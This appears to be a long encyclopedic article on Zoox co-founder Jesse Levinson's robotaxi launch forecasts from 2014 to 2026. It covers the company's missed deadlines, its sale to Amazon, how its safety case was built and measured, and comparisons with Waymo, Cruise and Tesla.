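# Jesse Levinson on robotaxi timelines and the autonomous vehicle industry's overpromising

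## The plan for a driverless service by 2020 (2014 to 2019)

A robotaxi is a self-driving vehicle in a fleet that carries passengers on request. By late 2017 almost 50 companies held permits to test autonomous vehicles in California, and several had told the public when to expect rides. Zoox, a Californian startup that Amazon bought in 2020, was unusual among them because it wanted to build its own vehicle, with no steering wheel or pedals, as well as the driving software and the ride service. It originally aimed to start carrying customers in 2020. Zoox opened a limited public service in Las Vegas in September 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and began charging fares there in August 2026, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026).

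Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, came from Stanford University, where he earned his doctorate under Sebastian Thrun, the first director of Google's self-driving car project. In 2007 Levinson helped write the navigation algorithms for Junior, a Volkswagen Passat that took second place in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for self-driving cars run by the US military's research agency. Second place won Stanford $1 million, and Levinson went on to lead the team's research, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jesse Levinson*. His co-founder, Tim Kentley-Klay, was an Australian designer and director of television commercials who had sketched a robotaxi but had no one to build it. Levinson hired a private investigator to check Kentley-Klay's background, found a couple of speeding tickets, and incorporated Zoox with him in July 2014. Kentley-Klay became chief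 executive.

### Levels of automation and stages of service

A predicted date for "self-driving cars" means little unless the speaker says how much the car does alone and who may ride in it. The industry describes how much a car does alone using a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. Levels 1 and 2 assist a driver who stays in charge, for instance by keeping the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. A Level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human but works only in set areas or conditions, such as one part of a city, or daylight. A Level 5 car works wherever a human could drive. Level 5 is much harder to reach than Level 4 because the company can't limit the car to streets it has chosen.

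Some early reports on Zoox use an older automation scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards. The highest level on that scale was Level 4, which meant full automation. *This Startup Is the Latest to Enter the Self-Driving Race* (Chew, 2016) used the term in that sense when it reported that Zoox hoped to launch Level 4 taxis by 2020. "Level 4" now describes a service limited to a defined area.

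Robotaxi services develop in stages. Companies first test with a safety driver, who can take over the driving, and then with nobody aboard who is expected to drive. Next come employee rides, free public rides and, finally, paid rides. A forecast of "picking up customers" suggests at least public rides, while a forecast of a commercial service suggests paid ones. Companies also need regulators' approval to move through these stages. Zoox got its California test permit in March 2016, needed another permit to carry passengers, and started charging fares only after it had a federal exemption.

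### The Stanford talk of May 2017

The 2020 target predates the company. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Zoox, the Robo-Taxi Start-up Taking on Google and Uber* (2015) traced it to a timeline that Kentley-Klay gave the website ReadWriteDrive in 2013. Under that timeline, Zoox would have a drivable prototype by the end of 2016, adapt it for public roads by 2019, and put taxis into a sunny city such as Las Vegas as early as 2020. At the time, Kentley-Klay had no team of engineers, and Levinson had not yet joined him.

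Zoox's founders gave their fullest early account of the plan on 17 May 2017, in a talk at Stanford with Tina Seelig, a professor there. Kentley-Klay said it was their first such event. Zoox had about 240 employees and $250 million from investors. Seelig asked the founders to picture the world in five, ten and twenty years, and said she hoped they would have launched within five. Levinson joked that the aim was not to run out of money by then. Answering seriously, one of the founders described a five-year vehicle programme that had begun in 2015 with "two guys, one laptop" and had to finish in 2020 with Zoox "ready to scale a fully autonomous mobility service in cities". He hoped to sit with a burger near San Francisco's Ferry Building and watch a Zoox vehicle collect a customer.

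That speaker was almost certainly Kentley-Klay. The transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Self-Driving Cars for Everyone* (2017) identifies few of the speakers, but the person who gives the date says "Jesse and I". A second transcript of the event, *Tim Kentley-Klay* (2017), attributes the passage to him. It mislabels some speakers (one of Levinson's answers is attributed to Seelig), so the phrase "Jesse and I" is better evidence. Seelig then asked Levinson whether it was true that mobile robots would pick her up anywhere she wanted. "That's the idea", he said, and went on to discuss the vehicles' computers and sensors. This was the closest he came that day to endorsing the plan. He agreed with her description of the product but didn't address the date.

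Seelig asked when people would see the vehicles on the road, and Kentley-Klay returned to the 2020 date. He said Zoox had "already launched" in 2015 on a private test track, where a phone app could summon a vehicle. A detailed roadmap ran from there to 2020, when the company wanted "the full thing", meaning a vehicle that could go from city streets to a freeway and cope with harsh weather. He used a word that can describe the start of a service, "launched", for summoned rides on a closed track, which are an early test several stages short of a service.

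He had opened the talk with a warning about this kind of optimism. Watching Google's self-driving programme from Melbourne in 2012 had drawn him into the field, but looking back, he said, "they kind of lied to us" by making the task look a little easier than it was. Later he named "unknown unknowns" as the biggest risk to Zoox. Yet the plan he described still ended in the same year as the timeline he gave in 2013.

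Levinson's part of the talk was more guarded about the state of the technology. He said that nobody had solved this type of problem before and that there was a big gap between the driver aids then on sale and "true Level 5 mobility". He explained the SAE levels and named Level 5 as the goal. Asked which single technology he would most like to see mature, he chose solid-state lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance without spinning parts. He wanted one that could see 150 metres in all directions and cost a couple of hundred dollars. Many companies were working on it, but none had succeeded. He did not say that the 2020 plan depended on such a sensor, but his answer shows how unsettled the hardware still was three years before the deadline.

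Levinson's boldest claim was that autonomous vehicles could prevent about 95% of accidents by staying attentive and avoiding stupid mistakes. He told a student that human error causes 96% of accidents, and argued that a vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar sees in all directions, reacts much faster than a person, and is never drunk or texting. Preventing the other 5% would require AI that understands people's gestures and emotions, which he said was "a bit farther out". Cutting accidents by 95% would be a twentyfold improvement, but Levinson summarized it slightly more cautiously as at least tenfold.

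This argument has two weaknesses. Even a flawless machine could prevent only the share of crashes that people cause, and a real one adds errors of its own. The argument also leaves reading other people's behaviour to the end, as a refinement, but a car needs some of that ability to get through an ordinary junction. Levinson made this point himself six months later, when he explained to the journalist Ashlee Vance how Zoox's test car handled a four-way stop. He said that a car which waits for a completely clear intersection "will annoy a lot of people". The software had to weigh the rules of right of way against what drivers really do. The 95% figure, even if it is right, therefore indicates how safe a finished system might be but can't be used to predict when it would be finished.

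### Forecasts elsewhere in the industry

Zoox's target date was typical of the period. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED audience that his eldest son was 11 and would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years. He said his team was committed to making sure the boy would not need one, which implied a date of autumn 2019. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride service by 2021. No such car had entered service by October 2022, when Ford announced that Argo AI, the developer it had backed for the purpose, would close. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Teslas would drive themselves by mid-2020 without anyone needing to watch the road. PYMNTS's *Zoox CTO* noted in 2025 that the autonomy Musk had been promising for years was "still not here".

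Google's project, which became Waymo, came close, making its first public launch in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). A driverless service by 2020 was therefore possible. But Zoox had set itself the same deadline despite starting about five years after Waymo and building its own vehicle, which Waymo had decided not to do, as Kentley-Klay remarked at Stanford.

The most telling doubt also came from Waymo, whose chief executive, John Krafcik, said in November 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints and that a car able to drive in every condition might never come. Waymo had the best claim to be ahead, and Krafcik had strong commercial reasons to say the opposite. If he was right, Levinson's stated goal of Level 5 was out of reach on any timetable, and the useful forecasts were about when and where Level 4 would work.

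Anthony Levandowski, a former leader of Google's project and a friend of both Zoox founders, objected more narrowly to Zoox building its own car. He called it "overly complicated, and the wrong way to go" in Bloomberg Businessweek's *$800 Million Says a Self-Driving Car Looks Like This*, from July 2018. In effect, Zoox had to beat Waymo at driving, Tesla at electric vehicles and Uber at ride-hailing, and trouble in any one of them could ruin the other two. The founders replied that a car designed around a human driver was the wrong starting point, and that doing everything in-house would let them improve it faster. Their reply supports the idea that the product would eventually be better, but it is hard to read as a case for an earlier launch.

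### From "by 2020" to "soon after"

*Zoox Gives First Look at Startup's Mysterious Robo-Taxi* (Vance, 2017) describes a rare ride that Kentley-Klay gave a journalist in November 2017. In a converted Toyota Highlander, one employee held a hand over the wheel and another watched a laptop, but neither had to step in during about ten minutes of dense San Francisco traffic. Kentley-Klay admitted that the drive "had been set up to succeed", in Vance's paraphrase, because Zoox had practised the route a great deal. Vance also reported that the founders no longer saw any technological hurdle to bringing self-driving cars to market, and that Zoox still planned to pick up customers by 2020. Kentley-Klay said, "Now it comes down to execution". Levinson claimed only "a pretty high degree of proficiency" in downtown San Francisco, on streets that Zoox had already mapped.

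One person who had ridden in the development version of Zoox's purpose-built vehicle in 2016 told Harris that it was an early prototype without a shell, and that "technology-wise it was not that impressive" (*Secretive Robotaxi Startup Zoox Prepares for Real-World Testing*).

By July 2018 the target for 2020 had shrunk from a service ready to scale in several cities to a first set of vehicles on the road. Bloomberg Businessweek, which reported the new target, wrote that Zoox would be lucky to last until then, even with the $800 million it had raised. The company had six prototypes, none of them legal on public streets, and had not begun hand-building its first fleet. The magazine quoted Levinson on sensor calibration, Zoox's supercomputer and Google's unclear aims. Both this article and Vance's presented the 2020 date as the company's, without quoting Levinson on it. But he was a founder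 of the company, and nothing he said in either article cast doubt on the plan.

Zoox kept its 2020 target after the board dismissed Kentley-Klay in August 2018. In September the company said it was still on track for a San Francisco service in 2020, according to *Local Company Driving to the Future* (2018) on the local blog Views by the Bay. It also received a California permit in 2018 to carry passengers with a safety driver, according to its own history (Zoox, 2026). Aicha Evans, a former Intel executive, became chief executive in early 2019, with Levinson as president and chief technology officer. In March Axios' *Zoox CEO Aicha Evans talks about solving urban mobility* (2019) still described the company's mission as launching a robotaxi service by 2020. The vehicle's design was finished and a pre-production prototype was on a private track. Evans would not say when the vehicle would be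 ready. Her test was whether she would let her two children ride in it without her, and her answer was "not yet".

In October 2019, Zoox announced that it was testing in Las Vegas and planned to open a service there. *Zoox says it will launch a robot taxi service in Las Vegas* (Hawkins, 2019) reported that the company would begin testing its purpose-built vehicle in 2020, the year it had originally planned to launch its service, and would start a taxi service "soon after". A company spokeswoman declined to tell Smart Cities Dive when the service would start, and a spokesman for the city said that the plan was "news to me".

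Levinson spoke at a Business Insider event in San Francisco the same month. The outlet reported that Zoox now hoped to have its fleet out by 2021, again without quoting him on the date. On stage, he rejected Musk's forecast with a "No" and then argued for patience. Almost 45,000 Americans were dying in car crashes every year, he said, but if companies rushed the technology, society would not accept it, and he did not think it should. He had used the death toll at Stanford to show how much room there was for improvement, but now he cited it alongside the risk of moving too soon, after self-driving tests by Uber and Tesla had ended in deaths.

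At the end of 2019, Zoox was running Toyota Highlanders with safety drivers in San Francisco and Las Vegas. The five-year programme had one year left, and the vehicle it was meant to produce had not yet been tested on a public road.

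## The 2021 target and the years without a date (2020 to 2023)

On 6 March 2020 Evans and Levinson appeared on Recode Decode, the journalist Kara Swisher's technology podcast, in an episode titled "Aicha Evans and Jesse Levinson: Self-driving taxis will be here in 2021". The episode's description, in Recode's *Aicha Evans and Jesse Levinson* (2020), was more modest: the vehicle "is planned to hit public roads before the end of 2021". A single test vehicle with Zoox staff aboard would fit the description but not the title, which implies taxis that people can hail.

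The title puts the two guests' names before the claim, which presents it as theirs, but neither the title nor the description quotes either of them giving the date. It is therefore safest to attribute 2021 to the programme. The date probably still came from the company, since Business Insider had given the same year five months earlier. Even the modest version of the claim was probably a retreat from the plan to start testing the purpose-built vehicle in 2020.

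### Running out of money

Recode's description also raised the question of whether the nearly $1 billion Zoox had raised was enough to compete, and it was not. The Reuters reporters Nellis and Lee, who saw the documents for the company's eventual sale, found that Zoox was burning more than $30 million a month in early 2020 and expected to run out of cash by July. At that rate, a year's delay cost at least $360 million, more than the company had raised in total by the time of the Stanford talk. In April Zoox cut about 100 jobs, a tenth of its staff, just after laying off about 120 contract workers, according to a CNBC report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Amazon Buying Zoox. Who Is Zoox?* (2020). It had also hired a bank to help find a buyer.

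Amazon announced on 26 June that it would buy Zoox for $1.3 billion in cash, about 60% below the $3.2 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2018. Cruise, the self-driving company backed by General Motors, had offered $1.05 billion while Zoox was in exclusive talks with Amazon, and Zoox did not respond. Amazon also had the option to lend Zoox $30 million on signing, roughly what Zoox spent in a month. Levinson would receive 40% of his compensation from the deal over three years instead of at the closing, which gave him a reason to stay.

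After the sale, Zoox had a single owner with plenty of cash, so it no longer needed to give investors a launch date to raise money. Zoox's leaders named no launch year when they unveiled the vehicle that December, and Levinson named none for Zoox in long interviews in 2021 and 2022. Nobody at Zoox gave the sale as a reason for dropping dates, and the pandemic and the missed 2020 target would have been enough to explain it.

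### The unveiling of December 2020

Zoox showed its purpose-built robotaxi to the public on 14 December 2020. The vehicle seats four people, who face each other, and drives equally well in either direction. It has a top speed of 75 miles per hour and can run for 16 hours on a charge. Executives said the factory in Fremont, California, could eventually build 10,000 to 15,000 a year. Levinson told Bloomberg TV that people had at times "ridiculed" Zoox, and he said the vehicle differed from other companies' concept cars because it had passed all the crash tests that US regulators require. Passing them was real progress on the vehicle's body, but crash tests measure how well a car protects the people inside it and are little evidence of how well its software drives.

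The executives would not say when the service would open but confirmed that it would not be in 2021, according to *Amazon's Zoox unveils robotaxi for future ride-hailing service* (2020), a Bloomberg report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. This contradicted the title of the Recode episode from nine months earlier. Nobody had yet ruled out a first drive on public roads in 2021, the date given in the episode's description.

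Zoox described its launch timing without naming a year. GeekWire reported that operations in San Francisco and Las Vegas were "coming soon". Evans told Bloomberg that the commercial launch would not come the next year but would not take as long as some people in the press and the industry were speculating. The Driven's *Zoox expects Amazon-backed self-driving car "a lot sooner than people imagine"* (2021) attributes the phrase in its title to her. The article's "next year" may mean 2021, because the remark closely matches the December 2020 interview, although the March 2021 publication date suggests 2022.

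Nothing could have proved Evans wrong, because she did not specify what people imagined. Bloomberg's own estimate in the same report, that the vehicles were "years from deployment", was also vague but proved correct, since the first public rides came four years and nine months later. Smart Cities Dive asked Zoox for the status and possible timeline of the Las Vegas service the company had announced in 2019, but company officials did not respond.

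### A safety condition in place of a date

Levinson explained the new position most fully in 2021, on a GeekWire podcast about Amazon. He said that Zoox's plan had changed very little since 2014, that the vehicle shown in December was its culmination, and that "now we're in the finishing touches to get it ready for public roads". He gave no date for putting the vehicle on public roads or for starting the service. He said Zoox would have to be able to say that the vehicle was "unambiguously and quantifiably significantly safer than humans before you unleash it". He thought it was "not appropriate" to run some experiments, find that the results looked good and then see what happened in the real world.

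The phrase "finishing touches" would have misled a listener who heard nothing else, because it suggests a wait of months. Levinson said the company was almost seven years old, which places the interview before the end of July 2021, so at least a year and a half passed before the vehicle carried anyone on an open public road. Elsewhere in the interview he sounded much further from finishing. He called autonomous driving one of the hardest technical problems of his generation, and said that a safety-critical device was "not something you can rush to market". When the host, Todd Bishop, asked about people who drive for a living, Levinson said they had many years before they needed to worry acutely. Part of the difference is that he was talking about different parts of the project. The vehicle's hardware may well have been nearly finished, but Levinson said work was continuing on what engineers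 call corner cases, which are rare and awkward traffic situations.

The condition Levinson set was harder for outsiders to check than a date. Anyone could have checked on 1 January 2022 whether Zoox's taxis were carrying passengers. But a date puts pressure on a company to hurry, and a company that is running late can claim to have met it by loosening its definition of a launch, much as Kentley-Klay had used "launched" for rides on a test track. Levinson's condition removed that pressure, but it also meant that Zoox could never be late, because he could always say that the vehicle was not yet safe enough. Evans's 2019 test, whether she would let her children ride alone, was a similar condition, and only she could judge when the vehicle had met it.

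Zoox could still break Levinson's promise by opening a service with a vehicle no safer than human drivers. To check whether it had, an outsider would need to know which events count (crashes, injuries or deaths), how large a margin is "significant" and which human drivers to compare against. Levinson specified none of these in the interview.

Zoox supplied some of the answers in August 2026, when it published the framework for its safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to deploy. The wording of its target had barely changed in five years. Zoox still aimed to be "significantly safer than a human driver", but now within the specific conditions for which it designed the vehicle, according to the text in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). Zoox makes the comparison using US crash and fatality data, adjusted for the roads it uses,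 according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) explained that the result is a predicted number of miles per collision, injury or death, which Zoox uses to decide whether new software can be released.

That makes the condition measurable, but Zoox measures it itself. Axios noted that the framework rests on the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. The framework also came eleven months after the public began riding in Las Vegas, so the first passengers had to trust that Zoox had met its own condition.

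An outside check looks more like the study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, published in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without knowing the number of miles driven, and the institute complained that most companies do not report it, according to Fortune (2026). Levinson's condition was a more responsible promise than a date, but for years it was much harder for the public to hold him to it.

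### The forecast for 2032

Levinson did give one year in this period, 2032, though for the whole industry and not for Zoox's launch. He gave it in a Forbes interview, *Part 3 In A Conversation With Zoox's Jesse Levinson*, which dates from about 2022, since he refers to 2032 as "a decade from now". The interviewer had raised the timeframe by asking which places outside America might have adopted the idea by 2030 to 2032.

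His answer grew firmer as it went on. He first said he hoped that most major urban areas in the world would have adopted the technology by 2032. A few sentences later, he said his "expectation" was that robotaxis would be "a primary way of getting from point to point" for someone living in a major city almost anywhere. He then said he strongly believed that they would be a very significant form of transport in all or almost all major cities. These are different forecasts, because a city could adopt robotaxis by letting one company run a few hundred, but they would have to carry a large share of its trips to be a primary way of getting around.

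Levinson also named the main obstacle, which was that Zoox would have to build every vehicle. Uber and Lyft had spread quickly because a driver and a customer needed little more than an app. He thought ten years left time for several versions of the vehicle and of the manufacturing strategy. When asked about problems, he brought up drivers' jobs himself and said it would be "many years before the actual macro trends change meaningfully". That statement fits his forecast only if most of the growth comes late in the decade.

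By August 2026 robotaxi service had grown, but it was still far from that level. Waymo was providing about 500,000 trips a week across 11 cities, according to Axios, or an average of about 6,500 trips a day in each. Zoox had carried nearly a million riders since opening to the public. Service on that scale is established, but it is not yet a primary way of crossing a big city, and Levinson's forecast covered almost every major city in the world. The weakest version of his forecast, adoption in most major urban areas, could still come true by 2032. The stronger versions would require much faster growth.

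In the Forbes interview, Levinson said that robotaxis in the first service might avoid some intersections for safety because they are so badly designed. At worst, a passenger would get in or out a block away from the ideal spot. He said Zoox might also stop the fleet in extreme weather, for half a percent or one percent of the year (44 to 88 hours). He thought accepting these limits was much better than waiting until the vehicles could handle "100% of everything".

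He was describing a Level 4 service, though at Stanford in 2017 he had named Level 5 as the goal. In December 2020, a caption to one of Zoox's own photographs of the vehicle, as GeekWire published it, still called it the "Zoox L5". Levinson did not say in 2022 that he had given up on Level 5, and he was speaking of early deployments, so he may have seen the limits as temporary. But he no longer treated Level 5 as a condition for launching. He was now planning a business around the kind of constraints that Waymo's Krafcik had expected to be permanent. This made an early launch more plausible than in 2017, because Zoox could avoid the hardest streets and days with the worst conditions. He said the approach would bring the technology to people "quite soon", but again gave no year.

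### First rides on public roads

Zoox had permission to test without a safety driver well before it put passengers on the road. In September 2020 California allowed it to test two vehicles with nobody behind the wheel, but not to run a taxi service. Zoox was the fourth company with such a permit, while about 60 could test with a safety driver. The permit covered a designated area near Zoox's headquarters in Foster City, in fair weather and on streets with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox Gets Green Light for Robotaxi Tests in California*.

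The purpose-built robotaxi first carried passengers on an open public road on 11 February 2023, after tests on private roads and a further approval from the state, according to Zoox (2023). The passengers were employees, and the route ran between two Zoox buildings a mile apart. The company's December 2020 video had shown Evans riding around a block in San Francisco, but presumably on streets closed to other traffic. By the time of the 2023 ride, Zoox had self-certified that the vehicle met federal standards, but NHTSA was still examining that claim.

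Levinson wrote on Reddit that the vehicle had driven the two-mile loop dozens of times and "never got stuck, paused, or had any issues whatsoever". The route had traffic lights and turns across oncoming traffic, so this was a fair but small test of everyday driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed the vehicle to operate only on weekends, in daylight and in good weather. Those conditions cover at most about a seventh of the hours in a year, whereas Levinson had told Forbes that an early fleet might run for 99% of them.

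If the 2021 forecast meant that the vehicle would reach public roads, as in Recode's description, the vehicle was a little over 13 months late, counting from the end of 2021 to February 2023. If it meant taxis for the public, as in the episode's title, they were about three years and eight months late, arriving in September 2025.

Evans told reporters that Zoox would not have put the vehicle on the road without "the line of sight for going commercial", but she declined to give a timeline (Roy, 2023, *Amazon's Zoox tests robotaxi on public road with employees as passengers*). Paid rides were three and a half years away. Levinson's forecast that day was about hiring, with Zoox on track to grow from just under 2,000 employees to 2,500 by the end of the year.

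Zoox began employee rides in Las Vegas on 16 June 2023, on a one-mile loop around its offices in the southwest of the valley, at up to 35 miles per hour. The company told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it had picked a route with unprotected turns and multi-way stops to put the vehicle "through its paces". Zoox still had no timeline for carrying customers, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Zoox autonomous robotaxi's hit the street in Las Vegas*.

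## Levinson's account of why it took longer (2024 to mid-2025)

By March 2025 Zoox was more than four years past its 2020 target, and the public still couldn't ride in its vehicle. That month Levinson told the HumanX AI conference in Las Vegas that it had taken longer than Zoox expected. According to PYMNTS, he said the company had underestimated the cost more than the time: "It's much more expensive relative to what we thought than it is time-consuming".

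Rough numbers support the comparison. The five-year programme that Kentley-Klay described at Stanford had by then run for about ten years, twice as long. In June 2025, Levinson told the president of the Society for Science, a US education charity, that the billion dollars Zoox raised before its sale to Amazon would have sounded great to him in 2014. But self-driving turned out to be "a multi-billion dollar problem", as CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on company funding* quotes him. If Zoox had kept spending $30 million a month, as it did in early 2020, it would have spent another $1.8 billion in five years. It also roughly doubled its staff by early 2023, so the actual total is probably well above that. If Levinson once expected to need about a billion dollars, the cost had at least tripled before Zoox opened to the public.

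### Reliability with nobody to take over

Levinson's main explanation was that a car has to meet a higher standard when nobody aboard can correct it. Working for an hour at a time is good enough for a driver-assistance system, but he said a driverless car has to work 99.9% of the time, then raised that to "a lot of nines".

The extra nines matter. Suppose "working" means completing a mile without a mistake that someone would have to correct. A system that succeeds on 99.9% of miles then fails about once every 1,000 miles. A private owner could drive for a month without seeing a failure. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each covering 100 miles a day, would have about ten failures a day.

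Each additional nine means ten times fewer failures. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so 99.9998% of miles are free of one. About 99.999999% of miles are free of a death. Many software failures would only stop the car, so a robotaxi can fail more often than people crash, but three nines, or 99.9%, is still far too low.

This partly explains why forecasts made in 2017 were too early. That November, Vance rode through San Francisco traffic for ten minutes without either employee stepping in, but a system that failed every 20 miles could easily have done the same. Getting from a good demonstration to a service takes several tenfold improvements, and after each one engineers have to drive about ten times as far to find the remaining failures. Anyone who judged progress by the quality of demonstrations would have expected to finish much too soon.

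### Smooth driving and the missing steering wheel

A car can also fail by being too careful. Levinson told the HumanX audience that the software might look at 300 things and flag one as a possible collision, and that overreacting produces "a really jerky ride". If software checked 300 objects ten times a second and saw a false threat in one check in a million, it would brake unnecessarily about every five and a half minutes. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by requiring more evidence before the car brakes, but then it reacts later to real threats.

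This is also a safety problem, though Levinson presented it as a matter of making the ride feel "seamless". The week after the conference, Zoox agreed to recall the software on 258 vehicles because of unexpected braking. In May 2024, motorcyclists had run into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that braked with safety drivers aboard. Both riders had minor injuries.

Zoox caused part of the difficulty itself by leaving out manual controls. Levinson said many "really good engineers" had wanted to keep a steering wheel and pedals in the robotaxi until the company could show that people seldom needed to take over. He called this "a comfort blanket" and said Zoox wanted to set itself apart from carmakers that describe driver assistance as autonomy.

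The engineers had a strong case. A vehicle with a steering wheel can carry a safety driver and earn fares during the years when the software still makes mistakes. Zoox could test its software that way only in the converted Highlanders, whose size, brakes and steering differ from those of the purpose-built robotaxi. The robotaxi itself had to be driverless from its first trip on a public road. Tesla later took the route the engineers had favoured. It began carrying passengers in ordinary Model Y cars in June 2025, with employees aboard to watch the driving, and introduced the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in September 2026. The comparison is loose because Tesla had almost two decades of carmaking behind it, but it shows that a company can work towards the same kind of vehicle without starting from it.

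Leaving out the controls also brought Zoox into conflict with federal rules. An NHTSA spokesperson told Gazetteer SF in October 2024 that Zoox had no federal exemption and that the agency was still investigating whether the vehicle met the standards. Levinson maintained that it did.

### Proving that the vehicle is safe

In June 2025 Levinson named a different obstacle, building the safety case, as "the biggest technical challenge". He said in CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on autonomous vehicle safety* that Zoox had to make the vehicle safer than a human driver in the same environment and then "prove that it's that safe".

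Deaths are too rare for a company to prove a robotaxi safe by driving it and counting them. If a vehicle causes fatal crashes at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a robotaxi's rate is no higher than a human's, the company must drive it without a fatal crash for so many miles that a vehicle with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. With r set to the human rate, that happens when rn is about 3, so n is about 3/r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

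NHTSA estimates that the US had about 1.1 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 270 million miles without a fatal crash. The exact requirement is slightly higher because some crashes kill more than one person, so there are fewer fatal crashes than deaths.

Zoox's robotaxis had driven a little over 3 million miles on public roads by August 2026, according to Axios. That is about 1% of the requirement. An average human driver would have a 97% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, and a driver ten times as dangerous would still have a 72% chance. Waymo's 220 million miles also fell short of the requirement, even before counting any deaths.

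Under the same rule, a company needs about 540 million miles without a death to demonstrate half the human death rate, and 2.7 billion to demonstrate the tenfold improvement Levinson spoke of at Stanford. Those miles count fully only if the software stays the same. Each update changes how the car drives, so some of the earlier record may no longer apply, but a company can't stop updating its software for the decades a small fleet would need to drive that far.

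The comparison is easier for less serious crashes, which are far more frequent. For police-reported crashes, the same rule requires only about 1.5 million miles without one to compare a vehicle with human drivers. Three million miles is therefore enough to learn something useful about those crashes, though a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths. The national death rate also includes deaths on rural highways and deaths involving drunk drivers at night, so a robotaxi that stays on city streets should be compared with people driving on the same streets. Zoox says it makes that adjustment.

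The rest of a safety case has to come from simulation and engineering. According to CEOInterviews, Levinson said that Zoox collects "millions and millions of miles" with its test vehicles, simulates even more, and can create traffic situations as difficult as it likes. A child running out between parked cars may appear once in many thousands of miles of real driving, but a simulator can present that scene thousands of times, with small changes, to every new version of the software. Engineers can also test components on a bench, work out what happens when one breaks, and add a backup. Levinson compared the vehicle's backup systems to the engines of an aircraft that can land after one fails.

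Simulated miles are weaker evidence than real ones, mile for mile, because the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave as engineers programmed or trained them to. Simulations also cover a limited range of risks. *Society alum revving towards future autonomous vehicles*, the Society's write-up of the conversation by Vargas, describes Zoox simulating every risk that its people and its AI "can think of". In 2017, Kentley-Klay had most feared the "unknown unknowns", which by definition nobody has thought of. Companies need real miles to find those and to check that the simulator predicts what happens on the road.

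### "Internal safety readiness" and the companies that closed

On 30 October 2024, five months before HumanX, Levinson announced at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco that Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi would soon begin employee rides in that city and on the Las Vegas Strip. "We have achieved that internal safety readiness", he said (Korosec and OKane, 2024, *Zoox custom robotaxis are finally coming to San Francisco and Las Vegas*).

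This was the condition he had set in 2021, and the word "internal" is accurate because only Zoox had judged whether the vehicle met it. At the time, the vehicle had driven only on limited employee routes and in Zoox's own tests, so the claim must have rested almost entirely on simulation, engineering analysis and miles driven in the Highlanders. That is a legitimate way to build a safety case, given the arithmetic.

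Levinson also told the audience, "We still exist." Korosec and O'Kane took this to refer to the shutdowns and mergers that had followed the industry's multibillion-dollar valuations. Ford's Argo AI had closed two years earlier. Cruise, which had tried to buy Zoox in 2020, was in serious trouble.

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, more than four years before Zoox charged anyone. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of withholding information about the crash, and Cruise left the San Francisco market. In December 2024, six weeks after Levinson's remark, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

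Cruise's end supports two parts of Levinson's account. Its spending confirms that the cost surprised the whole industry, and its crash is the kind of event he had in mind in 2019 when he argued that society would not accept a rushed technology. Asked about Zoox's slower pace in July 2024, Evans told Fortune (2024) that being first in tech had sometimes been good "and sometimes it hasn't". But Waymo also launched years before Zoox and kept growing, so Cruise's failure doesn't show that slowness is safe in itself.

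Zoox's survival is also weak evidence of how well it planned. After Disrupt, Elon Musk wrote that Levinson's company would be dead if Amazon had not "bailed out" its co-founder. Musk meant this as an insult, but Levinson came close to agreeing eight months later, when he said that running Zoox as a private company had been "literally becoming impossible". Argo and Cruise also had rich backers, but those backers stopped funding them.

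### The claim that Tesla's technology did not work

Musk was responding to what Levinson had said about Tesla on the same stage. Earlier that month Musk had promised driverless Teslas in California and Texas in 2025. Levinson replied that Tesla did not "have technology that works". Electrek's *Elon Musk snaps at Zoox co-founder over critical Tesla FSD comments* (2024) quotes him distinguishing a system that drives most of the time, until a person has to take over, from one "so reliable and robust that you don't need a person in it". He used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software himself and found that it usually did the right thing, which made him complacent until it made a mistake.

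This was true of Tesla in October 2024. Tesla stated on its website that the software required active supervision. Electrek put the average distance between critical disengagements, serious failures that made the driver take over, at about 150 miles. At that rate, about 99.3% of miles were free of such failures, short of even three nines (99.9%).

Levinson was also right about 2025. He dismissed the idea of a driverless Tesla service that year, according to *Elon Musk Rages at Self-Driving CEO* (Landymore, 2024). Tesla gave its first public rides without an employee in the car in January 2026. Progress was slow enough that in August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be driverless.

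Levinson went further in Business Insider, saying that society did not have the technology to drive as safely as a human with only cameras and a computer, and that "it's not close to existing". Tesla relies on cameras, whereas Zoox and Waymo add radar and lidar. Two years later Tesla was carrying passengers with no employee in the car in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla's fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles by December 2026, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

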